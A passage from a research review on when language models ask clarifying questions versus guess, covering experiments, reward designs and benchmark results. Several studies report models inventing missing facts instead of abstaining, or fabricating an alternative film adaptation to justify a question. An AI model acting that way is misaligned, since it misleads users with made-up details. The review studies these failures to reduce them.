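With the boards shown as images, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of instruction turns, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. With the boards described in text, the rates were 1.6%, 8.8% and 23.8%. Both newer models asked more than GPT-4.1, but GPT-5.5, the newest, asked much less than GPT-5. GPT-5's questions about images were also fairly well placed. It asked on 22% of the turns where the partner in the recorded game had chosen the wrong piece, and on 11% of those where the partner had chosen the right one. With text, there was no reliable difference between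 the two kinds of turn.

All three models were more likely to hold back from placing a piece when their stated beliefs were more spread out, and GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 held back much more often as instructions became vaguer. But among the placements the models did make, the entropy of their beliefs only weakly predicted which were wrong, with AUROCs between 0.55 and 0.66.

### What a badly placed warning does

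Poelitz and colleagues then studied whether expressions of doubt help the person giving the instructions. They showed 210 participants recorded exchanges from the instruction-giver's point of view and asked what they would do after each move. In these exchanges, the AI partner had chosen the right piece only 36% of the time. Each participant saw one of five versions.

| What the participant saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
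|---|---|---|
| The original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a precise description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with hedges on wrong moves only | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with hedges chosen by the entropy of the model's beliefs | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

People who saw only the original message couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. The AI partner had often just repeated the person's own vague description. Describing the chosen piece precisely cut acceptance of wrong moves from 78% to 57%, and adding well-targeted hedges cut it further to 36%. Because the researchers knew the right answers, they could target the hedges more accurately than any real assistant could, adding them to about half of the wrong moves.

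When the hedges depended on the model's own stated beliefs, they accompanied 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones. So 69% of the hedged moves were wrong, compared with 64% of all moves, which is barely better than chance. Participants accepted slightly fewer wrong moves and many fewer right ones than with the description alone, though neither difference was statistically significant. The participants judged recordings, and the study tested hedges rather than questions, but clarifying questions triggered by the same weak signal would probably also interrupt people at the wrong moments.

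### When the instructions invite questions

Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, tested whether models seldom ask about ambiguity only because nobody has invited them to. They used a game in which a speaker describes one of three coloured grids and a listener has to pick it out. Human listeners succeed 92% of the time. The researchers told three models to ask a clarifying question whenever they were uncertain.

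GPT-5-mini asked on 13% of the rounds (6% of the easy ones and 17% of the rest). It tended to ask about difficult rounds. In a separate run where it couldn't ask, it had got 29% of the rounds it later asked about wrong, compared with 9% of all rounds. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL asked on 24% of rounds, regardless of difficulty. The 7-billion-parameter version almost never asked, although it chose the wrong grid nearly half the time.

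The larger Qwen model's questions weren't much use either. Only 42% of its 116 questions were relevant to the task, and in some it asked which grid the speaker meant. One of the researchers answered each question as a helpful speaker would, rewording the description if the question was too general to answer. The model's accuracy on those rounds fell from 78% to 74%. The instruction got this model to ask questions, but the model showed little skill in choosing when to ask or what to ask about.

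In other set-ups, models ask too many questions. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) reports that a model prompted to choose between answering, giving several answers and asking for clarification overused clarifying questions on AmbigQA, the same collection Su and Cardie used. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) scores whole conversations and penalizes unnecessary turns. GPT-4.1, which had asked about 0.3% of Su and Cardie's ambiguous questions, came close to the best possible score, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro did better. K2-Think V2 often succeeded but took so many turns that its overall score was strongly negative.

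GPT-4.1 had the same pretraining and wrote one token at a time in both tests, so an inability to ask cannot explain why it didn't ask in Su and Cardie's test. Not asking looks more like a default that a different task and different instructions can change. This leaves open where the default comes from.

### How often people ask

One possible reason is that next-token prediction trains models to imitate human text. If people seldom ask clarifying questions, a base model will seldom ask them either, just as it seldom writes "I don't know".

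People ask clarifying questions fairly seldom, measured per turn. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) counted these questions in three sets of conversations. The questions made up 3.8% of the messages from language teachers, 3.1% from people giving emotional support, and 0.3% from people asking for charitable donations. When GPT-3.5 responded at the same points in these conversations, the share was 0.6% in the teacher's role and zero in the other two. Ali and colleagues cite research across languages in which someone sought to repair a misunderstanding every 84 seconds on average, but 84 seconds of talk can contain many short turns, so the rate per turn may still be low.

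People don't consistently ask about ambiguity either. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) studied 100 Minecraft dialogues in which an "architect" describes a structure and a "builder" makes it. About three-quarters of the dialogues contained a clarifying question. But when a phrase such as "the red end" could refer to two things, the builders almost never asked which one. They picked one, built something, and often checked afterwards with "like that?" They were more likely to ask before building when the architect had left out a detail, such as the colour of the blocks.

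Guessing is often sensible, because the architect can see a mistake and correct it at once. But it can also create extra work. One builder guessed what "now the same thing on the other side" meant and then had to redo much of the work. A model given the same instruction asked whether to mirror the blocks.

In 16 cases where a phrase could refer to more than one object, the human builders asked about none and Llama 3.3 70B asked about five. The model's instructions required it to ask if anything was potentially unclear, so its higher count doesn't mean it was naturally more careful. Older Llama 2 models asked more when the researchers prompted them to reason step by step. The comparison with human builders still suggests that imitating people too faithfully would be a poor way to learn when to ask. People can see a builder's guess on the board, but a chatbot's guess about what a user meant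 may be hidden in a fluent answer.

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) found that chatbots also rarely seek clarification in real use, doing so on 2% of their turns in two large sets of chat logs. In a third set, where people played the part of the assistant, the rate was also 2%. The paper emphasises that chatbot users clarified three times as often as the chatbots did, but human assistants are the fairer comparison, and the chatbots' rate was normal by that measure.

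The same rate of asking may still be too low for a chatbot. Users corrected the assistant on 18% of their turns in the chatbot logs, and on only 3% when a person played the assistant. The tasks differed, so the gap doesn't measure how many questions the chatbot should have asked but didn't. But people bring chatbots a much wider range of open-ended requests, and a rate that suits hotel bookings may not suit requests for career advice.

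Imitation is therefore a plausible reason that models start out asking few clarifying questions. Much of the training text isn't conversation, and in articles and FAQs an answer normally follows the question. Shaikh and colleagues cite earlier work in which models tended to follow instructions without being trained to, and they attribute this to such text. But imitation can't be the whole explanation, because assistants receive further training that could have made them ask more often.

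### Rating one reply at a time

The people who choose between responses in post-training usually see only one reply from the model, so they don't see how a clarifying question improves the next reply, after the user has answered. Herlihy, Neville and colleagues at Microsoft and the University of Maryland conjecture in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (2024) that judging single replies teaches models to answer too soon.

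Suppose a request has two equally likely readings, and a reply scores 1 point if it satisfies the user and 0 otherwise. A guess scores 0.5 on average. A question scores 0, but if the user answers it, the second reply can score the full point. A rater who judges only the first reply will therefore favour the guess. Raters may also misjudge what a real user wanted, or prefer a long reply that covers many possibilities because they don't have to act on the reply themselves.

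Herlihy and colleagues used a language model to classify 600 real requests, and it labeled more than 23% as lacking information needed for a good answer. One example was "A friend of mine barely talks to me anymore and I don't know why." GPT-4 answered most of these requests directly. It asked or hedged more often as requests became vaguer, so the missing information had some effect on its responses.

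They then simulated users who wanted films that met up to four conditions but who might mention only one of them. Replies that began with a question scored nothing at first, but after the simulated user answered, they led to better recommendations than immediate answers did. The advantage was greatest for the vaguest requests. Judging only the first reply can therefore penalise the better strategy, but the researchers didn't train any models under different rating schemes, so the experiment doesn't show that such ratings caused GPT-4's behaviour. The simulated users also answered every question patiently, which real users may not do.

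The 2023 study of human conversations by Shaikh and colleagues comes closer to testing the cause. They trained Mistral 7B on example dialogues and then on preferences between responses, saving ten versions during each stage. They compared when each version and people asked clarifying questions, asked follow-up questions or acknowledged what someone had said. Training on examples had no consistent effect on how closely the model matched people, but the match worsened steadily during preference training. A likely reason is that 13.8% of the preferred responses contained a question of any kind, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones.

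The evidence on clarifying questions is thin. They made up 0.5% of the model's messages after training on examples and 0.9% after preference training, compared with 3.1% for people. So preference training did not make these questions rarer, and the numbers are too small to tell much about whether the model asked them at worse times. Follow-up questions did become rarer, falling from 20% of messages to 16%. Telling GPT-3.5 to ask more raised its follow-up questions to 42% of messages, well above the human rate of 28%, but its agreement with people about when to ask did not improve much.

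### Rewarding answers, stage by stage

Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests favour guessing. Their argument also applies to clarifying questions, because developers who choose models by such tests will tend to choose ones that answer instead of asking. Training can also favour answering directly, if a program rewards each response that contains the right answer to a mathematics problem. Neither effect depends on next-token prediction.

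*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful evidence on the stages of training because it includes a base model. The researchers collected more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't simply answer. One asks how much medicine to give a dog, stating the prescribed dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. A reply counted as abstention if it asked for the missing information, admitted ignorance or pointed out the problem. The researchers tested a Llama 3.1 base model, then versions of it from successive stages of Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe.

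Abstention rose for most kinds of question during training on example dialogues and on preferences, so post-training did not simply suppress the base model's willingness to express doubt. The main exception was questions whose context lacked a necessary detail, like the one about the dog. On these, the post-trained versions abstained less than the base model, and the sharpest drop came during training on example dialogues. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that those dialogues contained too few such questions.

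The final stage of the recipe, which rewarded answers that a program could check, reduced abstention. In a separate comparison, two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the versions they were built from, even on mathematics. They often made up the information that a question lacked. Their written reasoning contained more expressions of doubt than their final answers did, and letting one of them reason at greater length raised its accuracy but did not improve its abstention.

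The AbstentionBench result seems to conflict with Madge and colleagues' finding that reasoning led to more questions. But Madge and colleagues told their models to ask when an instruction was unclear, while the models in AbstentionBench had to decide for themselves. Reasoning may help a model notice that a request is missing information, but training that rewards only final answers may teach it to guess what is missing.

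AbstentionBench doesn't count clarifying questions separately, so we can't tell from it how often the base model would have asked one. The base model might also have received credit for abstaining when it had only gone off topic. Even so, the drop during training on examples makes it harder to blame either next-token prediction or post-training alone. That stage is part of post-training, but it still trains the model to predict the next token, so whether the model learns to ask for the dog's weight depends on what the assistants in its examples do.

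## Can models learn when a clarifying question is worth asking?

Example dialogues can teach a model to ask for the dog's weight, but a model that copied them too broadly would ask about everything. Models also need a way to tell which questions are worth a user's time. Decision theory offers one, the value of information, which *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to work from 1956 and 1966. By this rule, a model should ask when the expected gain from knowing the answer outweighs the burden of asking.

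### What an answer is worth

Suppose a request has two readings with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and that a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. A model that answers immediately should choose the more likely reading, for an expected score of 0.6. If it asks first and the reply shows which reading is right, it can score 1. The question is therefore worth 0.4, and the model should ask if the inconvenience to the user, measured in the same units, is below 0.4. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, it should ask only if the inconvenience is below 0.05.

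A question is worth more when the stakes are higher. If the right answer is worth 10 instead of 1, the question about the 0.95 and 0.05 readings is worth 0.5. No single confidence threshold, such as "ask when less than 80% sure", can therefore suit every task. A question is also worth less if the model lacks the knowledge to use the reply. If the model gets only 70% of answers right even when it knows which reading is meant, answering at once scores 0.42 in the first example and asking scores 0.7, so the question is worth 0.28.

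A clarifying question can be useless even when a request has two equally likely readings. If a traveller asks for the train to the airport and the same train serves both terminals, there is no point in asking which terminal. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states that a reply cannot have positive information value if it doesn't change the agent's beliefs, what the agent may do, or the value of any action. Entropy alone is therefore a poor basis for deciding when to ask. People may follow a similar rule. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that they ask when their best available action risks a large loss compared with what they could achieve with full information. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, contains similar guidance about weighing the risk of a wrong assumption against the drawbacks of asking.

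The downside of asking varies too. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers agents whose tasks all depend on one person's attention. An agent can search for a missing detail, which leaves the person free to help with another task, or it can ask and do other work while it waits.

To apply the rule, a model needs calibrated beliefs about what the user meant. Suppose the true probabilities of two interpretations are 0.6 and 0.4, but the model assigns them 0.95 and 0.05. If asking carries a penalty of 0.1, the model will calculate that asking gains only 0.05 and will answer at once, although asking would have yielded 0.3 more per request on average. The model must also assign value to later turns, because a question brings no benefit until the user replies.

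### Calculating the value before each reply

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had models carry out this calculation during a conversation. Write V for the expected score of the best action under a given set of beliefs. Then

value of a question = Σ_y P(reply y) × V(beliefs after y) − V(beliefs now)

The model writes out a probability for each possible intention. For each candidate question, it estimates how likely each reply is, then writes out its probabilities again as if the user had given that reply. A program calculates the value of each question and puts the most valuable one to the user if its value outweighs the burden of asking. Otherwise the model acts. Each candidate question has a fixed set of replies, such as yes and no, so the sum has few terms.

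Dong and colleagues tested this method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. They report that, without any tuning, it matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The alternatives were never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold, among others. The table shows Gemini's results on a mixture of two games, in which a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correctly guessed animal.

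| Cost per question | Best alternative | Its score | Score with the value rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Confidence threshold of 0.9 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Confidence threshold of 0.9 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Always five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Confidence threshold of 0.5 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | No questions | 0 | −0.96 |

The best alternative changes with the penalty for asking, which is the main argument for a rule that takes the penalty into account. With accurate probabilities, the rule could not do worse on average than asking nothing, since it calls for a question only when the expected benefit exceeds the penalty. The score below zero in the last row therefore suggests that Gemini overestimated what its questions would achieve. Dong and colleagues checked the models' calibration and found it reasonable on animals but worse on diagnoses, where the stakes were higher.

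Looking only one question ahead can cause the opposite mistake. With 100 equally likely animals, a question that rules out half of them raises the chance of a correct guess from 1% to 2%, so the formula gives it a value of only 0.01. If each question carries a penalty of 0.05, the rule would guess immediately, even though seven such questions would identify the animal for a total penalty of 0.35.

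The experiments also used ready-made questions and possible actions, so they mainly tested how well a model decides when to ask, rather than how well it writes questions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) relaxes this constraint by having a model sample several questions and several actions, then comparing the best question with the best action.

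### Prompting a model to check for ambiguity

An early method, *CLAM* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2022), used separate prompts to detect ambiguity and to ask a clarifying question. It put no numbers on the burden of asking or the stakes of a wrong answer. The first prompt listed a few questions marked as ambiguous or not, followed by the user's question, and the probability of the next token being "True" served as the ambiguity score. If the score was high, a second prompt told the model that it had to ask a clarifying question, and the model wrote one. The model then answered with the whole exchange in its context.

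The test used 200 trivia questions and an ambiguous version of each. "Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born?" became "Where in England was she born?" A second language model, which had the original question, played the user. To discourage needless clarifying questions, the test gave a correct answer only 0.8 credit if the model had first asked for clarification when the trivia question was already clear.

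| Method | Score with the penalty | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 as it came | 34.3 | 34.3 |
| A prompt telling it to ask if the question is ambiguous | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Always ask | 48.3 | 53.5 |
| CLAM | 54.4 | 54.8 |

The gap between the two columns gives an idea of how often each method asked needlessly. It implies that, across 400 questions, 105 correct answers came after a needless clarifying question when the model always asked, compared with about 7 for CLAM. Simply telling this model to ask when necessary had little effect, but making it classify the question first had a large one.

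These ambiguities were easy to spot because a pronoun with nobody to refer to clearly shows that something is missing. Detection and prompting have both been much less successful on AmbigQA's search queries, where a second reading may depend on an obscure fact.

### Training on what happens after the question

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) changed the training instead. Like Herlihy and colleagues, they suspected that rating each reply on its own discourages models from asking questions, so they judged replies by how the conversation went afterward.

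The researchers began with search queries for which several people had supplied answers, and treated each different answer as what a different user wanted. For each query, a model wrote six clarifying questions and one direct answer. A simulator replied to each question as each user would, and the model then gave its final answers. Each question and direct answer was scored by the share of users who got the answer they wanted. If a direct answer satisfied one of two users and a question led to the right answer for both, the question scored higher. If the question helped only one of them, the scores tied and the direct answer was preferred. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation to train the model on the resulting pairs.

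This scheme counts the value of later turns and applies a small penalty for asking. It also accounts for the model's existing knowledge, because a question earns no credit if the model can't use the reply.

The table gives F1 scores for models that always asked a clarifying question. F1 measures the overlap between a model's answer and the answer the user wanted.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
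|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers only | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Example clarifying questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| The same, then preferences from a standard reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| The same, then preferences from simulated later turns | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

The last two rows differ only in how the candidate questions were ranked, so they are good evidence that ranking questions by their consequences produces better ones. The size of the gain is less certain. Llama 3 improved from 31.2 to 42.9 even on queries with only one accepted answer, where there should have been nothing to clarify. The simulated user had the desired answer in its prompt. Zhang and colleagues discarded replies that contained it, but the rest could still have included hints that a real user, who doesn't know the answer, couldn't give.

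Learning when to ask was harder. A version of Llama 2 that could choose between asking and answering requested clarification on about 56% of queries and scored 24.3, compared with 23.4 when it asked equally often but at random. Its choices agreed with human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices. A separate classifier trained to decide when to ask agreed with the labels more often, at 59.0%, but led to a slightly lower score of 23.9. Human labels may therefore be the wrong target for a model that often lacks the knowledge to use a clarification, but the advantage over chance was small on every measure.

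### Rewards over a whole conversation

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the idea to longer exchanges about documents, code and mathematics. For each candidate reply, a simulated user with a hidden goal continued the conversation for a few turns, and the reply's reward was the average over several such continuations of

task success − min(λ × length in tokens, 1) + a judge's rating of the interaction

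The second term penalizes the user's reading and writing, and λ sets how steeply. Wu and colleagues used these rewards to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model in several ways. The most interactive version raised accuracy on mathematics from 11.0% to 16.5%, compared with 12.5% for a prompt that encouraged questions. On code, it raised the share of programs that passed their tests from 9.3% to 13.0%, compared with 11.0% for the prompt.

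Wu and colleagues isolated the effect of looking ahead by training other versions with the same reward components applied only to the immediate reply. On the document task, rewards that covered later turns led to better documents, shorter conversations and more interaction. In one coding example, a user asked for a function to split a text file into words without specifying the details. A reward for immediate helpfulness favoured a reply that made several wrong assumptions, while the forward-looking reward favoured one that asked about the missing details.

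Unlike most research on clarifying questions, this study also tested its model with real users. Each of 201 people wrote a document with one of three assistants. Those with CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied than those with the original model, and spent 10.4% less time. They spent 15.6% less time than people whose assistant was only prompted to ask questions. Some people in that prompted group complained that the assistant asked the same things repeatedly, and a few CollabLLM users had a similar complaint.

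A test on questions about short passages, a task not used in training, shows more clearly how well the trained model chose when to ask a clarifying question.

| Model | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16% | 10% |
| CollabLLM | 53% | 28% |

Training more than tripled how often the model asked for clarification on ambiguous questions, but it also nearly tripled how often it asked on clear ones. If one question in ten were ambiguous, about five in six of CollabLLM's clarifying questions would be unnecessary. Whether that is too many depends on how much of a burden they are to users, and people in the writing study seemed content to answer them.

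### Showing a model its own answers

The methods so far leave the model's beliefs about the user implicit or have it express them as numbers. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026) instead show the model a sample of its own answers, a method they call Belief-Augmented Generation. The model answers a question ten times, then receives a new prompt with the question, the ten answers and advice on interpreting them. It should ask for clarification if the answers address different readings of the question, decline if they contradict one another on the facts, and answer if they mostly agree. After receiving clarification, it can repeat the procedure and choose between answering and declining.

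Baan and colleagues tested six models on 1,832 AmbigQA questions, with Gemini 2.5 Flash simulating the user. By default, the models asked a clarifying question or declined to answer on only 3% of the questions. The table shows the accuracy of two of the models, with the full method's results taken from the best of three prompts.

| Model | Direct answer | Told it may ask or decline | The same, with its ten answers |
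|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 40.1% | 42.8% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1% | 67.4% | 69.8% |

These figures leave out the questions that a model declined. A model with 40 right answers out of 100 could reach 63% by declining 37 of the questions it would have gotten wrong, without answering any more correctly. Declining accounted for most of Qwen's improvement. Most of Gemini's gain came from the instructions rather than the sampled answers.

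Seeing the sampled answers made the models' decisions follow their uncertainty. Qwen3 14B and Gemini answered directly when their ten answers agreed, and asked or declined more often as the answers diverged. The instructions alone did not produce this pattern. But the models were poor at telling an ambiguous question from a gap in their knowledge. When they saw the samples, between 55% and 64% of the questions they chose to clarify were ambiguous, compared with 52% to 55% of those they answered directly. Four of the six models, including Gemini, identified ambiguous questions better with the instructions alone.

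Baan and colleagues' examples suggest why. When a model's answers named different actors for the same film role, it sometimes invented a second adaptation of the film to explain the difference and asked which version the user meant. The user would have no idea what the question referred to.

Models also tend to attribute their uncertainty to the user's wording in other settings. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gave models questions they had failed to answer and had them choose whether to search for more documents, ask the user, or reason for longer. GPT-4o identified 76% of the ambiguous questions, but only 41% of the questions it called ambiguous actually were. Llama 3 70B identified 97% of them, but only 39% of the questions it called ambiguous were. About 38% of the benchmark's questions were ambiguous, so a model that called every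 question ambiguous would have been right nearly as often. For example, a model given a clear question about yoga classes in New York and an irrelevant document about London might ask whether the user meant London.

The remedy proposed there is for the model to write the follow-up question first and then consider who could answer it. If the question has one factual answer, the model should search for it. If several answers would fit, the model should ask the user. If the follow-up repeats the original question, the model has probably failed to understand that question and should reason further.

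### Rewarding accurate statements of doubt

Better confidence estimates would help with any of these decisions, and two studies from 2026 train models to state them. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) first sampled several answers to each question and measured how much they differed in meaning. Using questions with known answers, they converted this spread into a probability that the model's answer was wrong. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to state that probability, with the reward

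1 − max(0.05, |stated probability − target|)

If the target is 0.30 and the model states 0.10, its reward is 0.80. Any stated value within 0.05 of the target gets the maximum reward of 0.95. The model produced its answers beforehand, so the reward could not change them.

| Training | Calibration error, trivia and search questions | AUROC | Calibration error, unseen mathematics | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
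| None | 42.0% | 0.52 | 32.2% | 0.54 |
| Reward based on whether the answer was right | 15.7% | 0.83 | 33.3% | 0.67 |
| Reward based on the spread of answers | 7.2% | 0.82 | 3.2% | 0.67 |

The middle row uses the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, which should also lead to honest probabilities. The model trained with it separated right answers from wrong ones as well as the model trained with the new reward did, but its calibration did not carry over to mathematics. A graded target may be easier to learn from than a single right or wrong result, though tests on one small model aren't enough to establish that.

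In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) mainly reward a model for stating a confidence that matches how consistently it gives the same answer, with correctness as a secondary goal. The model also predicts how well its stated confidence will match that consistency. Among replies that match better than average, training more strongly reinforces those where this prediction is accurate. They report improvements of up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning.

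Neither reward directly teaches a model to notice ambiguity, because both rely on differences between sampled answers. If an assistant names the same tennis champion every time someone asks who won the US Open, its answers don't differ, and training would teach it to state high confidence even though half the users might have meant golf. Covering such cases would require sampling different interpretations of the question, as INTENT-SIM tried to do.

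### Choosing the right question

A model may correctly decide to ask a question but ask the wrong one. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tested this with problems that lack exactly one necessary fact, where the model chooses a question from a list. In a simple example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the model must say how many are left. The only useful question is how many eggs she had at first. By the value rule, asking how many she ate has no value, because the problem already gives that number.

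OpenAI's o1-preview chose a correct clarifying question in 91% of school math problems written in words and 98% of those written as equations. But the best score was only 50% on logic puzzles and 47% on planning problems with stacked blocks. An ordinary search program that traced up to ten steps back from the goal found a correct question in 99.8% of the logic puzzles and 94% of the planning problems.

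Trouble solving the underlying problem doesn't fully explain these failures. When Li and colleagues kept only the logic puzzles that a model could solve with the missing fact restored, its accuracy at choosing the question rose by at most about one point. Choosing the question requires working out which unknown fact would settle the conclusion either way, and a model could be good at following given facts to a conclusion without having learned to do this.

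Recognising that a problem lacks a fact was partly separate from the skill of choosing the right question. In another test, models could reply "not sure" when a fact was missing. Across models and problems, doing this well correlated only weakly with choosing the right question, with rank correlations from 0.09 on logic to 0.29 on equations. On planning, 42% of the problems lacked a fact, but three leading models said "not sure" in fewer than 5% of cases when asked to answer directly. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones are much better at logic and planning, so the scores are probably out of date. The distinction still matters for training, because rewarding a model for admitting doubt does not teach it what to ask.

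### Asking questions one token at a time

All the language models in these experiments write one token at a time, both before and after the changes that made them ask more questions. CollabLLM, for example, learned to ask about details it had previously assumed when its rewards changed. Writing one token at a time therefore doesn't prevent a model from asking a useful question.

Next-token training doesn't prevent models from learning to ask clarifying questions. Kuhn and colleagues repeated their experiment with an earlier GPT-3 model that had only been pretrained. When the prompt called for a clarifying question, the model wrote a suitable one for 97 of 100 ambiguous trivia questions, but it was worse than the later model at detecting which questions were ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues trained models on example questions using the ordinary next-token loss, and this stage produced between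 41% and 60% of the total improvement over direct answers. The examples taught the models how to ask but not when, because they made the models ask every time.

Deciding when to ask remains the weaker skill, partly because a model may not know enough to notice that a question is ambiguous. This problem is separate from how models write or what rewards they receive. For example, AmbigQA includes the question "Who is the female singer on Gimme Shelter?" Merry Clayton sang on the recording, and Lisa Fischer sang the part on tour. A model that doesn't know about the tour has no reason to ask which performance the user means, and many people wouldn't ask either.
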